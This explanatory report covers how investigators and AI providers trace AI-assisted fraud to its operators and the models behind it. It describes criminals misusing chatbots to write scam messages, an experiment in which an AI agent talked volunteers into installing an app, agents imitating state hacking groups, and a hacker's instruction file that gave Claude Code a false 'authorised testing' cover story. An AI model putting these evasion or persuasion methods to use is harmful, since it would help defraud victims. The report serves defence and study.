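# Tracing AI-enabled fraud campaigns to their operators and the models they use

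## What does it mean to trace an AI-enabled fraud campaign?

AI-enabled fraud is fraud in which criminals use an AI model for part of the work, such as writing or translating messages, making fake documents or holding part of the conversation with a victim. Tracing it means using the evidence it leaves, such as a web address, a phone number or a series of prompts in a company's records, to identify the people who run it and the software they use. Providers, the companies that run AI models and sell or give access to them, do some of this work, and messaging services, banks, police forces and academic researchers do the rest.

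People who complained to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported losing $17.7 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Many victims don't report scams to the authorities. In the Global Anti Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026), a survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets, 9% had lost money to a scam in the past year and only 3% had reported one.

Little is known about how much of this fraud involves AI. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all the losses people reported to it that year. That count depends on victims noticing AI. In investment scams, complaints that mentioned AI made up $632 million of more than $8.6 billion in losses, and the FBI takes the gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan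 and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 145 insiders of romance-and-investment scams. All 34 who were asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so this result can't be generalised to the whole industry. Still, the true share of losses involving AI seems to be at least 4%, and is probably well above that. The share also doesn't show how much AI was used, since a scam with one AI-translated greeting counts the same as a fully automated one.

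### Three separate questions

Tracing a scam can mean finding out whether it belongs to the same campaign as another scam, who operates it, or which model it used. A campaign is a set of scam activities that one operator carries out over time for one purpose. The operator is the person or group in charge.

An invented case shows how answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A website called Alder Gold sells non-existent bullion to pensioners in Canada. A dating agency called Blue Lantern takes deposits from men in Brazil. Both sites carry the same visitor-tracking code and send customers to the same crypto wallet. An investigator using only a browser can conclude that one group probably runs both. She still doesn't know the group's name or whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

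In a different version of the case, the two sites share nothing visible, but police arrest the man who rents Alder Gold's server, and he confesses. Alder Gold's operator is now known, but he has wiped his laptops, and nobody can say what wrote his emails or whether he also ran Blue Lantern.

In another version of this example, an AI provider searches its records and finds that one account generated Alder Gold's sales pitch, word for word, two days before the site went up. This identifies the model used, at least for that pitch. But the account holder signed up with a throwaway email address, connected through a VPN (a service that hides a user's real network address) and never mentioned Blue Lantern.

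Operator attribution is a judgement about who runs a campaign or where they are. Model attribution is a judgement about which AI model produced a piece of content or powers a scam tool. The two overlap in real cases, because a provider that finds scammers on its own service learns both which model they used and something about them. The provider finds a cluster, which is a group of accounts that seem to belong together because the same evidence links them. The cluster may be one team in a much larger business, or it may combine two groups that bought the same kit. A trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica trading site, including its source code, sold for a little over $200. Model attribution can also have several right answers, since a group may write with one model and make its pictures with another.

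### How an organised scam works

*Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) divides a scam into a ping, a zing and a sting. The ping is the first contact, such as a text from a stranger, a reply under a Facebook post or a paid advertisement. The zing stirs up an emotion that makes the target easier to manipulate, such as affection, greed or dread of an unpaid bill. The sting takes the money. One message can be both the ping and the zing, as when a stranger offers absurdly high pay for trivial work.

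At the ping, the first contact with a target, scammers use models to write and translate advertisements and opening lines that sound less foreign. In one case OpenAI published, the advertisement led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what he was looking for, and then sent him to the messaging app Telegram.

Building a victim's trust (the "zing") takes up most of the labour. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar and found that 87% of the staff worked on first contact and trust-building. Their abstract applies the figure to scam labour in general, but one division is weak evidence for that. Workers paste a victim's messages into ChatGPT and ask for a reply, or ask it to rewrite a clumsy draft in the voice of an "upper-class professional". They use face-swapping software for occasional video calls. OpenAI's *Scam operations*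 (2025) describes a group that faked whole WhatsApp conversations among half a dozen imaginary investors, translating each conversation from Chinese in a single block, so that a newcomer would think they had joined a group of satisfied investors.

For the sting, scammers use AI to generate fake material such as the forged passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and trading-platform screens in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). People still do most of the talking. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that senior staff take over at this point because a mistake would waste weeks of grooming.

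Most of the scam activity that OpenAI had disrupted by October 2025 used AI within existing kinds of scam, and most requests were for simple tasks like translation. Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could carry out the zing alone. For a week, 22 volunteers each exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). The size of the gap means little, because the human partners had six hours of training and recommended a different app from the agent's. But the agent did keep up the conversations for a week, using models that newer ones have since surpassed. In the compounds, the main obstacle to automation was cost, as insiders said that trafficked workers were still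 cheaper than automated access to a model.

Scam businesses also use AI for office work. Users in OpenAI's cases had ChatGPT translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount to aim for in the final extraction. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. One user who wanted tax advice gave his occupation as "scammer". Such requests can help an investigator more than scam messages such as love letters, which reveal little about the business behind them. A dormitory list shows the size of the business, and a status report shows its departments.

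### Who is at the keyboard

The person typing the messages often works for the operator and may be held captive. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations, most of which are in South-East Asia. Many work in scam compounds, which are walled and guarded sites that can hold thousands of people. The managers typically come from transnational criminal networks. Most of the other workers were deceived about the job or the conditions before they arrived. The 300,000 includes both willing and unwilling workers, and nobody has a good count of either group.

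*UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia's multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) summarizes survivors' accounts of confiscated passports, working days of up to 19 hours, and torture for missing a quota. One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound. OHCHR considers people to be trafficking victims if a syndicate deceived or coerced them into this work, regardless of what they first agreed to, and holds that states should not punish them for crimes they were forced to commit.

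A device, a log-in or a photo from a sign-up check may therefore lead investigators to a captive. To succeed, operator attribution has to look beyond that person and identify whoever sets the quotas and collects the money. Providers can sometimes tell that people are being coerced without knowing which ones. In the network that OpenAI described in July 2026, users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, but the company could not determine any individual's circumstances. A lot of fraud has nothing to do with compounds. OpenAI has also banned lone fraudsters and networks that probably worked from Nigeria.

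### How scammers reach a model, and what each route leaves behind

The simplest way for an operator to use a model is through a direct account with a service such as ChatGPT. This also leaves the most evidence, because the provider's logs can hold prompts, outputs, sign-up details, payments, devices and network addresses. Some of those details are misleading. For example, 30 of the 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reached ChatGPT through a VPN, which hides the user's own network address.

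API access lets a customer's own software send prompts to the model and collect the answers, without anyone typing into a chat window. A scam chatbot works this way. The provider can identify the customer's account and its traffic, but the people talking to the chatbot appear only as text, if at all. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and outputs. An investigator may later find account and billing records but no text to compare with the scam messages.

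A reseller obtains model access and passes it on to others. The provider sees the reseller's account, which may mix a fraudster's prompts with a student's homework questions. Finding the end user depends on the reseller's records, and a reseller who serves criminals has little reason to keep them.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run privately, so its developer gets no logs. Any evidence would be on the scammers' own machines, with the company that rents them a server, or perhaps in the text itself. If another company hosts the model as an online service, that company may have logs.

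Nobody has published a reliable count of how often fraud groups use each route. Most publicly documented cases involve direct accounts, partly because providers publish what they can see. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had strict orders to avoid Chinese models, for fear of government surveillance. That fear makes sense for a service hosted in China, but much less for a downloaded copy, which sends nothing back to its developer.

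### Who holds the evidence

| Holder | What it can usually see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Prompts, outputs, sign-ups, payments, devices and network addresses on its own service | Whether anyone sent the text, and whether a victim paid |
| Messaging service | Accounts, phone numbers, groups, and messages that users report | The content of end-to-end encrypted chats, and what wrote it |
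| Advertising platform | The advertisements, who paid for them, whom they targeted | What happened after the click |
| Web host | Site files, the customer's contact and payment details, visitor logs | The private chat that sent people to the site |
| Bank or crypto exchange | Transfers, account holders, connected accounts or wallets | The story that persuaded the customer to pay |
| Police | Seized devices, testimony, records they can compel | Evidence abroad, and crimes that nobody reports |
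| Victim | Their own side of the whole conversation, with its links and payment details | Other victims, and the people behind the persona |

A victim of the fake dating agency with the chatbot receptionist would have gone from a social media advertisement to the chatbot, then to Telegram, then to a bank transfer or digital wallet. Each company saw one part of that path. OpenAI had the scammers' inputs, which suggested that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but it could not verify either figure. The bank could have checked the payments, but a transfer doesn't show that the victim had first talked to a chatbot.

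Scammers widen these gaps on purpose. Gressel and colleagues found that they persuade promising targets to move from dating sites to encrypted apps, where the dating site's safeguards no longer apply. According to OHCHR, the proceeds typically move through mule accounts (bank accounts that other people lend or sell to the criminals), then through crypto wallets and informal brokers, and back into ordinary banks. Police can compel the disclosure of more of these records than anyone else, but the operator, the victim and the server may be in three different countries.

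Investigations tend to start with a tip. One that OpenAI published in July 2026 began with a lead from WhatsApp. Companies often share indicators, which are traces such as domains, phone numbers or wallet addresses that the recipient can search for in its own records.

### "Likely", "very likely" and "high confidence"

Findings about operators often use the vocabulary of intelligence agencies, which give ordinary words fixed meanings. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the office that oversees the US agencies, defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%. An analyst who uses "very likely" correctly can expect to be wrong up to one time in five.

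Confidence, unlike likelihood, measures how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Anyone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that heads has an even chance. An analyst relying on one informant might think a scam group is very likely Cambodian but have low confidence in that estimate, because a second informant could overturn it. ODNI tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers mix them up, and it attaches no percentages to confidence.

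The directive does not bind AI companies. OpenAI wrote that the July 2026 network "very likely originated in Cambodia" and was "likely" operating in or around the city of Poipet. It used the stronger term for the broader claim, as it should, but gave no percentages. In 2025 OpenAI placed another centre "highly likely" in Myanmar, a phrase that does not appear on the US scale. Reading such terms as a ranking, with "very likely" firmer than "likely", is safer than converting them into numbers. A judgement like the one about Poipet counts as operator attribution even though it names only a place.

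## How do reused assets show that separate scams share an operator?

The investigator who connected Alder Gold, the invented bullion dealer, with Blue Lantern, the invented dating agency, relied on reused assets. These are things an operator uses in more than one scam, such as a tracking code, page template, persona photo or payment account. Operators reuse them because replacing everything takes time and money. An operator who loses sites every few weeks will usually copy an old one and change the name. Researchers use these reused assets to sort scams into clusters.

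### From a pile of sites to a group

Linking scams to a shared operator starts with collecting scam sites and messages. Victims' reports are the easiest source, but they arrive late because somebody has to notice the scam first. In *The Poorest Man in Babylon*, Muzammil, Pitumpe and colleagues (2025) avoided this delay by watching for new sites. Browsers treat a site without a security certificate as unsafe, and certificate issuers list the certificates in public logs, so most new scam sites appear in those logs. Their system, Crimson, processed about 6 billion domain names from the logs in the first eight months of 2024, filtered them by keywords, and used language models to classify the remaining sites. It flagged 43,572 sites as cryptocurrency investment scams. The models correctly classified about 88% of a test sample of 300 sites, so the collection probably includes some legitimate businesses.

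Next, the investigator extracts indicators from each item. Software can search a page's source code for text formatted like an email address, phone number or wallet address. It can also compare page designs. Muzammil and colleagues reduced a screenshot of each home page to a 64-bit fingerprint and counted two pages as having the same design if at least 56 bits matched.

The investigator then links any two items that share an indicator and groups all the items that are connected, directly or through other items. If sites A and B list the same phone number, and sites B and C use the same wallet, all three fall into one group, even though A and C have nothing in common. This chaining can follow an operator who changes one thing at a time. But if the wallet belongs to a payment company with thousands of customers, that one link may merge two large, unrelated groups.

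The last step is to test the weak links between sites. An investigator can remove a suspect indicator and see whether the remaining ones still connect the group, look for a second link of a different kind, or probe the sites directly. In July 2026 the security firm Whalebone examined an investment scam whose domains mostly sat behind Cloudflare, a service that relays visitors to a site and hides the real server's address. A vast number of honest sites also use Cloudflare, so sharing it is weak evidence of a common operator. Whalebone therefore requested a page address specific to one campaign on ten of the domains. All ten returned the same fake news article, which is good evidence that they led to one system. The firm connected more than 400 domains to that system.

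### What each kind of trace can show

Operators discard domain names, which are cheap, but many register them in a recognisable pattern, such as in batches, through one registrar (a company that sells domain names) or with one email address. Researchers at Infoblox, a network security company, started from one site reported in Taiwan and found more than 350 related domains by comparing how the owners had registered and hosted them, according to TechNode Global. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributed thousands of fake investment platforms to one actor, partly because of their consistent registration.

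IP addresses, which identify servers, are weaker evidence. Two-thirds of the sites that Crimson flagged shared an IP address with another scam site, and Muzammil and colleagues took this as a sign that a limited number of scammers run much of the trade. But budget hosting companies put many customers on one server, and one such company, Hostinger, hosted about a quarter of the sites, so some sites that share an address probably have different operators. The researchers placed 88% of all their sites in at least one cluster, but that figure counts shared IP addresses and shared scripts such as translation tools and price charts, so it doesn't show that 88% of the sites belong to operators who run several.

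An analytics code sends visitor statistics to a particular account, so the same person normally receives the statistics from two sites with the same code. A match is misleading when someone copies a whole page and forgets to remove the code. A shared account is also much stronger evidence of a common operator than shared software. Malwarebytes' *Massive AI investment scam network spans 15,500 domains* (2026) describes a campaign that used Keitaro, a commercial advertising tracker that ordinary marketers also use.

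Phone numbers, email addresses and messaging handles are stronger evidence of a shared operator, because they have to work for victims to reach the scammer. Muzammil and colleagues found one phone number on 74 sites. A victim reported losing $1,346 to one of these sites in October 2023. That site was gone by the time the researchers wrote, but others with the same number were still online. However, the most widely shared identifier in their collection, found on 719 sites, was a handle from GitHub, where programmers publish code. It may well belong to someone who wrote software used in a site template, rather than to a scam operator.

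Wallet addresses can connect scams that look nothing alike. DomainTools' *Idolized Crypto Scams* links a set of fake celebrity giveaways to a larger set of fake token sales through a shared wallet and a registration pattern. Analysts can also link wallets to each other using the public record of transactions. If two Bitcoin addresses fund the same payment, one person probably controls both. However, the wallets that Muzammil and colleagues saw on more than one home page were often dummies, displayed beside invented withdrawals to make the site look busy. Victims saw the real deposit address only after logging in.

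An operator's habits may help link scams when payments leave no usable trail. In address poisoning, a thief sends a tiny payment from an address resembling one the victim uses, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong one. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) proposes linking thieves by the distinctive way they run the scam. This can work even after they have passed the money through a mixer, a service that pools many people's coins to hide where each one went.

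A shared persona photo can link two fake recruiter or romance profiles, and a reverse image search will often find the real person it shows. But IT Brew (2026) reports that suppliers sell packages of stolen pictures, known as "character sets", so two scammers who use the same face may only have bought from the same supplier.

### Seven thousand sites, 25 campaigns

In an early study, *Tracing Cryptocurrency Scams*, Phillips and Wilder (2020) showed how much different kinds of evidence can add to one another. They studied 7,000 scam sites, using archived snapshots because most of the sites on their starting list had already gone offline. They first sorted the sites by wording, which gave 171 types. The largest type had 1,359 sites, all promising that a celebrity or a cryptocurrency exchange would send back more money than the visitor paid in.

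They then regrouped the 1,560 sites in the five main types of this advance-fee scam, ignoring the wording and comparing analytics codes, the registrant's email address and country, the registrar and the IP address. They used DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of similar items and leaves out isolated ones. It found 25 campaigns averaging 17 sites each, which covers only about 425 of the 1,560 sites. The method cannot show whether the rest had separate owners or one owner who avoided reusing assets.

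Twenty-nine percent of the campaigns ran more than one type of scam. One campaign ran three types at once across 43 sites. The sites were on neighbouring Russian IP addresses, and many were registered with the same email address. Two sites with different pitches can therefore easily have the same owner.

Phillips and Wilder suspected that they had also counted some operators twice, because an operator who changes host and registrar looks like a new one. To check, they compared the wallets used in each campaign, after removing addresses that seemed to belong to exchanges and similar services, which unrelated scammers can share. The remaining wallets tied eight of the 25 campaigns to a single owner, so the 25 campaigns had at most 18 operators. They would have missed this link using the web evidence alone.

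### Answering the scammers

Job scams are harder to collect, because the scammer often sends the site's address only after some conversation. The system in *Anansi* (Pitumpe and Rahmati, 2026) contacted the phone numbers behind reported job offers and posed as an interested applicant. A language model wrote the replies in the voice of an invented person, and a human stepped in if a reply sounded artificial. The system then signed up on the "task" sites that scammers recommended, where victims rate products for imaginary wages. It obtained wallet addresses by asking customer support where to send a deposit.

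Between April 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gathered 29,209 messages from 7,028 phone numbers, and 1,901 of the scammers they contacted replied. Wording produced the biggest clusters. After the researchers removed personal names and brands, 600 opening messages were identical. One home-page template appeared on 42 of 218 sites. Stronger evidence produced much smaller clusters. The most common domain came from 13 scammers, the most common wallet from nine, and the most common Telegram handles from four each.

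The small clusters probably understate how connected these scams are. One scammer gave the researchers a different deposit address each time they asked, explaining that each was valid for 30 minutes. Two victims who paid that scammer an hour apart would therefore have different addresses. This is only one scammer's practice, and others are less careful, since nine gave out the same wallet.

Redirects have a similar effect. One domain imitating the American retailer Target showed a maintenance notice, then sent the browser to a different address each time it reloaded. Two people who clicked the same link could therefore report different sites. Pitumpe and Rahmati noticed this because their software used a real browser and visited repeatedly. The destinations were all under two domains that shared an IP address, and all had the login page in the same place. The researchers' domain clusters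 still count such addresses separately, so the clusters are too small.

### How much is a match worth?

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a match suggests that two sites share an operator. It is the chance of seeing the match if one operator runs both sites, divided by the chance of seeing it if different operators run them. Multiplying the odds of a shared operator before considering the match by this ratio gives the odds after considering it.

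The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that two scam sites, Alder Gold and Blue Lantern, share an operator start at 1 to 1,000. Both sites carry the same analytics code. If 5% of pairs with the same operator share a code, and only one in 100,000 unrelated pairs do, then a shared code is 5,000 times as likely when the operator is the same (0.05 divided by 0.00001). Multiplying the starting odds by 5,000 gives 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, which is near the bottom of the range American intelligence analysts call "very likely".

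Now suppose the two sites share only a page template that a dealer has sold to many buyers. Half of same-operator pairs might share it, but so might a tenth of unrelated pairs. The match is therefore 5 times as likely if the sites have the same operator. That raises the odds of a shared operator to only 1 to 200, so the sites almost certainly have different operators even though they look alike.

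If Alder Gold and Blue Lantern share a wallet as well as the code, and the wallet is independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100, the odds that they share an operator rise from 5:1 to 500:1.

| Evidence (invented numbers) | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a shared operator | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Sold template | 5 | 1 to 200 | 0.5% |
| Analytics code | 5,000 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
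| Analytics code and independent wallet | 5,000 × 100 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| Analytics code and a wallet copied along with it | 5,000 × 1.125 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |

The final row shows what happens when the clues are not independent. A rival might have stolen Alder Gold's whole page, including the analytics code and a dummy wallet. Most unrelated sites that share the code would then share the wallet too, because both were copied together. If 80% of them do, compared with 90% of same-operator pairs that share the code, the wallet's ratio is only 0.9 divided by 0.8, or 1.125. An investigator who multiplied by 100 would report near certainty when the evidence supports 85%. Even ten matching items may be little stronger evidence than one if they were all copied together.

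False links do more damage in large collections. Crimson's 43,572 sites form about 949 million pairs. If the invented rates for the analytics code applied to them, the code would correctly link about 47,000 pairs and wrongly link about 9,500. Any one link would still have 5 to 1 odds of being correct. But links chain together, and thousands of false ones could join most of the collection into one cluster that wrongly appears to have a single operator. Automated clustering therefore needs stricter rules than an investigator needs when comparing two sites by hand.

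### Kits that anyone can buy

Criminals buy and sell scam templates. *Scaling the Fraud Economy* (Le Touz and Wójcik, 2026), a report for Infoblox, describes a market that it calls "pig butchering as a service". Pig butchering is the criminals' own name for grooming a victim before taking the money. SC Media's *‘Pig butchering-as-a-service’ provides ready-to-use kits, infrastructure* reports that Infoblox bought access to the customer-management panel of one supplier, UWORK. Suppliers also offer registered SIM cards, stolen social media accounts and fake finance apps. Security Boulevard's *Service Providers Help Pig Butchering Scammers Scale Operations* (2026) quotes the Infoblox researchers' warning that "countless criminal networks can use the same template".

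Investigators can still use a template to find scams quickly. Netcraft's *Recent Cryptocurrency Investment Scam Campaigns* counts 5,390 blocked domains in a single campaign, identified by the page title "The Official App Website 2025". Working out who owns such sites is much harder. In *Clusters and Copies*, Klom (2024) spent 40 days monitoring 436 investment-scam sites built from four templates. Klom could not determine whether each template had one owner running many sites or a seller with many customers, and found evidence for both.

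Investigators can begin to tell a kit's buyers apart by looking at traces other than the site design. Eventus Security describes scam sites with nearly identical layouts that split into more than 100 groups, still interconnected, when sorted by registrar, host, advertising account and similar traces. Infoblox found many decentralised groups using one family of investment-scam templates, but hosting patterns and technical fingerprints that the company keeps private suggested that at least one large actor controlled a large share of the sites. Outsiders can't check the private fingerprints, but publishing them would show scammers what to change.

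Scams that share technical infrastructure may use the same supplier without their operators working together. Group-IB, another security company, recommends comparing security certificates and the requests that sites send to their servers, but notes that the same ones can appear across several criminal groups. A match is still useful in such cases because it may expose a shared service, and closing that service would hurt all of its customers.

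Investigators rarely find out whether the scams they grouped together really shared an operator. *These 81 Investment Platforms Were Part of a Scam Network* (Farran and Lozovsky, 2025) describes an exception, in which a leak showed reporters the true structure of one operation. The 81 brands looked like competing brokers, but internal files showed that one operation ran them all from call centres in Israel, Cyprus, Bulgaria and Spain, tracked them on the same spreadsheets and moved their takings through the same shell companies. An outsider could have noticed that 49 of the brands claimed to be Swiss and that three gave the same street address in Zurich, but the conclusive evidence was all on the scammers' own computers.

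The reporters also obtained files from a separate scam call centre in Georgia, which ran at least six brands that resembled the others in every way. Clustering the brands by appearance would have combined the two operations.

### Does AI make scammers look alike?

Some of these links exist because scammers avoid tedious work. A scammer sends 600 copies of one message because writing 600 versions is tedious, but a language model can write them in minutes. AI can weaken a likelihood ratio in two ways, by making one operator's messages differ from each other and by making different operators who use the same few models sound alike. The same applies to page text and code. Klom expected template fingerprints to help find new scams only until site builders use generative AI more widely.

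That change was limited in the job scams that Pitumpe and Rahmati studied up to January 2026, where identical messages were widespread. The researchers also ran 25 Telegram profile pictures through an AI-image detector, which flagged three, and traced the other 22 to real people's social media accounts. If scammers switched to a new AI-generated face for every persona, reverse image searches would be much less useful.

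So far, operators seem to use AI more to produce extra pages than to hide the connections between them. TechRadar reports that the operators in the 15,000-domain campaign that used Keitaro generated headlines, sales copy and images with AI but kept nearly the same infrastructure from domain to domain. SecurityWeek describes about 150 domains impersonating law firms and expects AI to make such cloning faster and cheaper. More pages would then look alike whether or not they share an operator.

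The most direct tests of whether AI erases an attacker's style come from network intrusions, where hackers break into an organisation's computers. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told agents all running on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, to imitate five well-known state-backed hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea. (The industry calls such groups APTs, short for "advanced persistent threats".) Each agent got a description of its group drawn from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques. The researchers ran 20 experiments on two simulated networks, each with an AI defender.

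All 20 attacks began by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. The supposed groups differed only later, in the ten experiments on an office network where the attackers got further in. In those experiments, 55% to 80% of the agents' techniques appeared in the real group's profile. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now pass for a state-backed group, and that attribution by technique is collapsing.

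The results don't fully support that conclusion. All five groups' profiles include the same opening moves, so some of the similarity predates any use of AI. The profiles list dozens of techniques each, which makes a partial match easy, and the agents used at most about a third of the relevant ones. Real groups also use custom malware and encrypted communications with the machines they take over, and the agents used neither. All the main experiments used one attacking model and one software framework, so the shared habits may be peculiar to that combination. In eight of the ten office-network attacks, for example, the agents used the defender's own administration tool against the defender, a technique that was in none of the profiles. That habit seems more likely to identify the model or its framework than any group.

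Attackers can be hard to tell apart even when they don't use AI. In *ARCANE*, Weinberg (2026) tested whether evidence gathered over many intrusions would identify the group behind a new one. He simulated 96 campaigns by eight state-backed groups and summarised each as 24 numbers, covering features such as VPN use, working hours and preferred tools. His method, which revised its estimate of the responsible group with each new campaign, named the right group 30.7% of the time. A simpler method that compared each campaign with an average profile scored 43.2%, and random guessing would score 12.5%. The gap between the two methods could be due to chance, but the more elaborate one clearly didn't improve accuracy.

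The simulated groups were too similar to tell apart reliably. On a scale where 1 means identical, two campaigns by the same group scored 0.848 on average, and two by different groups scored 0.802. Neither adding more past campaigns nor having the attackers hide their tracks better made a consistent difference. Since Weinberg generated the data himself, the similarity partly reflects how he set up the groups. He suggests adding evidence about which servers and networks attackers reuse, but did not test this.

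Both studies give fraud investigators a reason to put little weight on style. Fluent English, tidy code and a polished sales script once hinted at a particular team, but now they may only show that someone had access to a good model. A fraudster could also ask a model to copy a rival's scripts, much as the agents imitated Lazarus, the North Korean group. But neither study tested the links that fraud investigators depend on most. Unlike a hacker, who can work without contacting the victim, a scammer has to give victims a link to click, an account to message and a place to send money. If two victims pay into the same wallet, their payments are still linked even if a model has reworded the website.

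Operators can also break those links by paying for new domains, phone numbers and wallets for every scam, and the 30-minute deposit addresses show that some already do. Investigators then have little public evidence to connect the scams. If the group wrote its messages with a commercial model, the provider's account records may still link the scams to each other.

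## How do AI providers find linked accounts in their own records?

Much of the public evidence on how AI providers link accounts comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and most of it concerns spying, propaganda and hacking rather than fraud.

### What the records can prove

Some of a provider's records show what a customer asked for. Others show how the customer signed up, paid and connected.

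| Record | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | That an account produced a particular text, and often what the text was for | People paste in other people's words and lie about their purpose |
| System prompt (standing instructions that software sends with each request) | That several accounts run the same tool | Tools and their instructions get copied and sold |
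| Sign-up details | An email address, a phone number, and batches of accounts opened together | The details may be false, bought or stolen |
| Payment | One card or billing account behind several accounts | The card may be stolen, or an employer may pay for many staff |
| Network address | The connection that a request came through | A VPN, an office or a phone network can put many people behind one address |
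| Device | Several accounts on one machine | Families, internet cafés and scam compounds share machines |
| Timing | Work shifts, or accounts that start when others stop | Honest colleagues also keep the same hours |
| API key (the secret code that identifies a customer's software) | Which customer pays for a request | Someone may have stolen the key |

A provider can tie an account to a published text by matching the text to the account's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a post on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet, that exactly matched text Claude had generated. Longer matches are stronger evidence. A match on one stock sentence would prove little, because a model may give the same sentence to many customers.

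Users who hide their identity when they sign up can also reveal it in their prompts. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so staff at three Iranian propaganda bodies signed up using VPNs and foreign phone numbers. They repeatedly named their employers, locations and roles in their conversations. Fraud groups make similar mistakes, as the Myanmar scam centre did with its dormitory list.

Standing instructions are useful evidence of linked accounts because they recur across sessions. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a hacker who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. In every session, the tool read the hacker's instruction file, which contained attack methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. If a second account had loaded the same file, it would almost certainly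 have been connected to the first.

A scam's system prompt can also look legitimate. A China-based studio used Claude to run the personas in a network of deceptive dating apps, with a system prompt that resembled one for an ordinary role-play product. Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

API keys can point to an innocent person. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, data thieves stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anyone who looked only at the key would have blamed the victim.

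### From a first lead to a ban

Suppose a messaging service sends an AI provider the sales pitch of Alder Gold, the invented bullion dealer. An investigator at the provider searches for the text and finds the account that generated it. The card that pays for this account also pays for two others, one of which has been generating messages in Portuguese for Blue Lantern, the invented dating agency. The card links two websites that have nothing visible in common. But strangers can end up using the same stolen card, so the investigator looks for a different kind of link and finds that both accounts load the same unusual instructions.

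Investigations can also begin inside the company. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as "likely fraud" and "harmless", may flag a user's request or the model's answer. Users send in reports too, and Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists these alongside the company's own detection systems.

Several of Anthropic's cases began with outside tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, led the company to an account producing Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about someone who kept returning to OpenAI's service, and Anthropic then found an account writing Kenyan political tweets in batches of 50. In 2025, public reporting led Anthropic to accounts that North Koreans were using to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, and private exchanges with other organisations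 led to more such accounts.

After a provider searches for related accounts, a person has to judge what the accounts were doing. A classifier may flag someone who pastes a suspicious message into a chatbot to ask whether it is genuine, or a bank that asks for sample scam emails to train its staff. A reviewer who reads the whole exchange can usually tell these users from scammers.

The provider then decides how many accounts to ban and when. In its work against companies that secretly copy Claude's abilities, Anthropic tries to work out which organisation is behind a set of suspicious accounts instead of banning them one by one. Waiting can expose more of a network, but in a fraud case it also gives the operator more time to take people's money.

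Finally, investigators turn what they learned into new detection rules. After the extortion case, Anthropic began developing a classifier for that type of activity, added another detection method and gave technical indicators to partners. Investigators can also base rules on behaviour, even when the accounts and addresses change. One person in Bangladesh produced fake political news with a script that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic built detections around the operation's habits because it expected the person to open new accounts.

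### How strong are the published links?

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains some of the clearest public statements about what connected one account to another. None of the cases discussed here involved fraud, but a fraud investigator would find the same kinds of link.

Three operations that monitored dissidents for Chinese police and state security bodies came from a small set of accounts. Two of them shared a commercial VPN exit node, the server through which a VPN's customers reach the rest of the internet. A shared exit node is weak evidence of a link by itself, but it is stronger here because both operations did similar work for similar bodies. Even so, Anthropic thinks the three operations had separate operators: an individual analyst, a police academic and a municipal bureau.

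In another surveillance case, Anthropic linked a second group of accounts to the first through "shared infrastructure". It had high confidence that one actor was behind both groups, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor working for the government. It did not specify the infrastructure, so outsiders can't tell whether the accounts shared something distinctive, such as a private server, or something common, such as a VPN.

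A correct link between accounts can still lead to the wrong person, as a biology case shows. Anthropic found an account that someone had used to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. It traced the operator's logins to proxies (servers that relay other people's traffic) shared with an already banned account farm (a business that opens accounts in bulk). The account turned out to belong to a reseller, with more than a dozen unrelated customers using it. The proxies therefore led to the supplier and did not help identify the scientist who wanted the grant. Anthropic had the same difficulty with accounts it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, some of which also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

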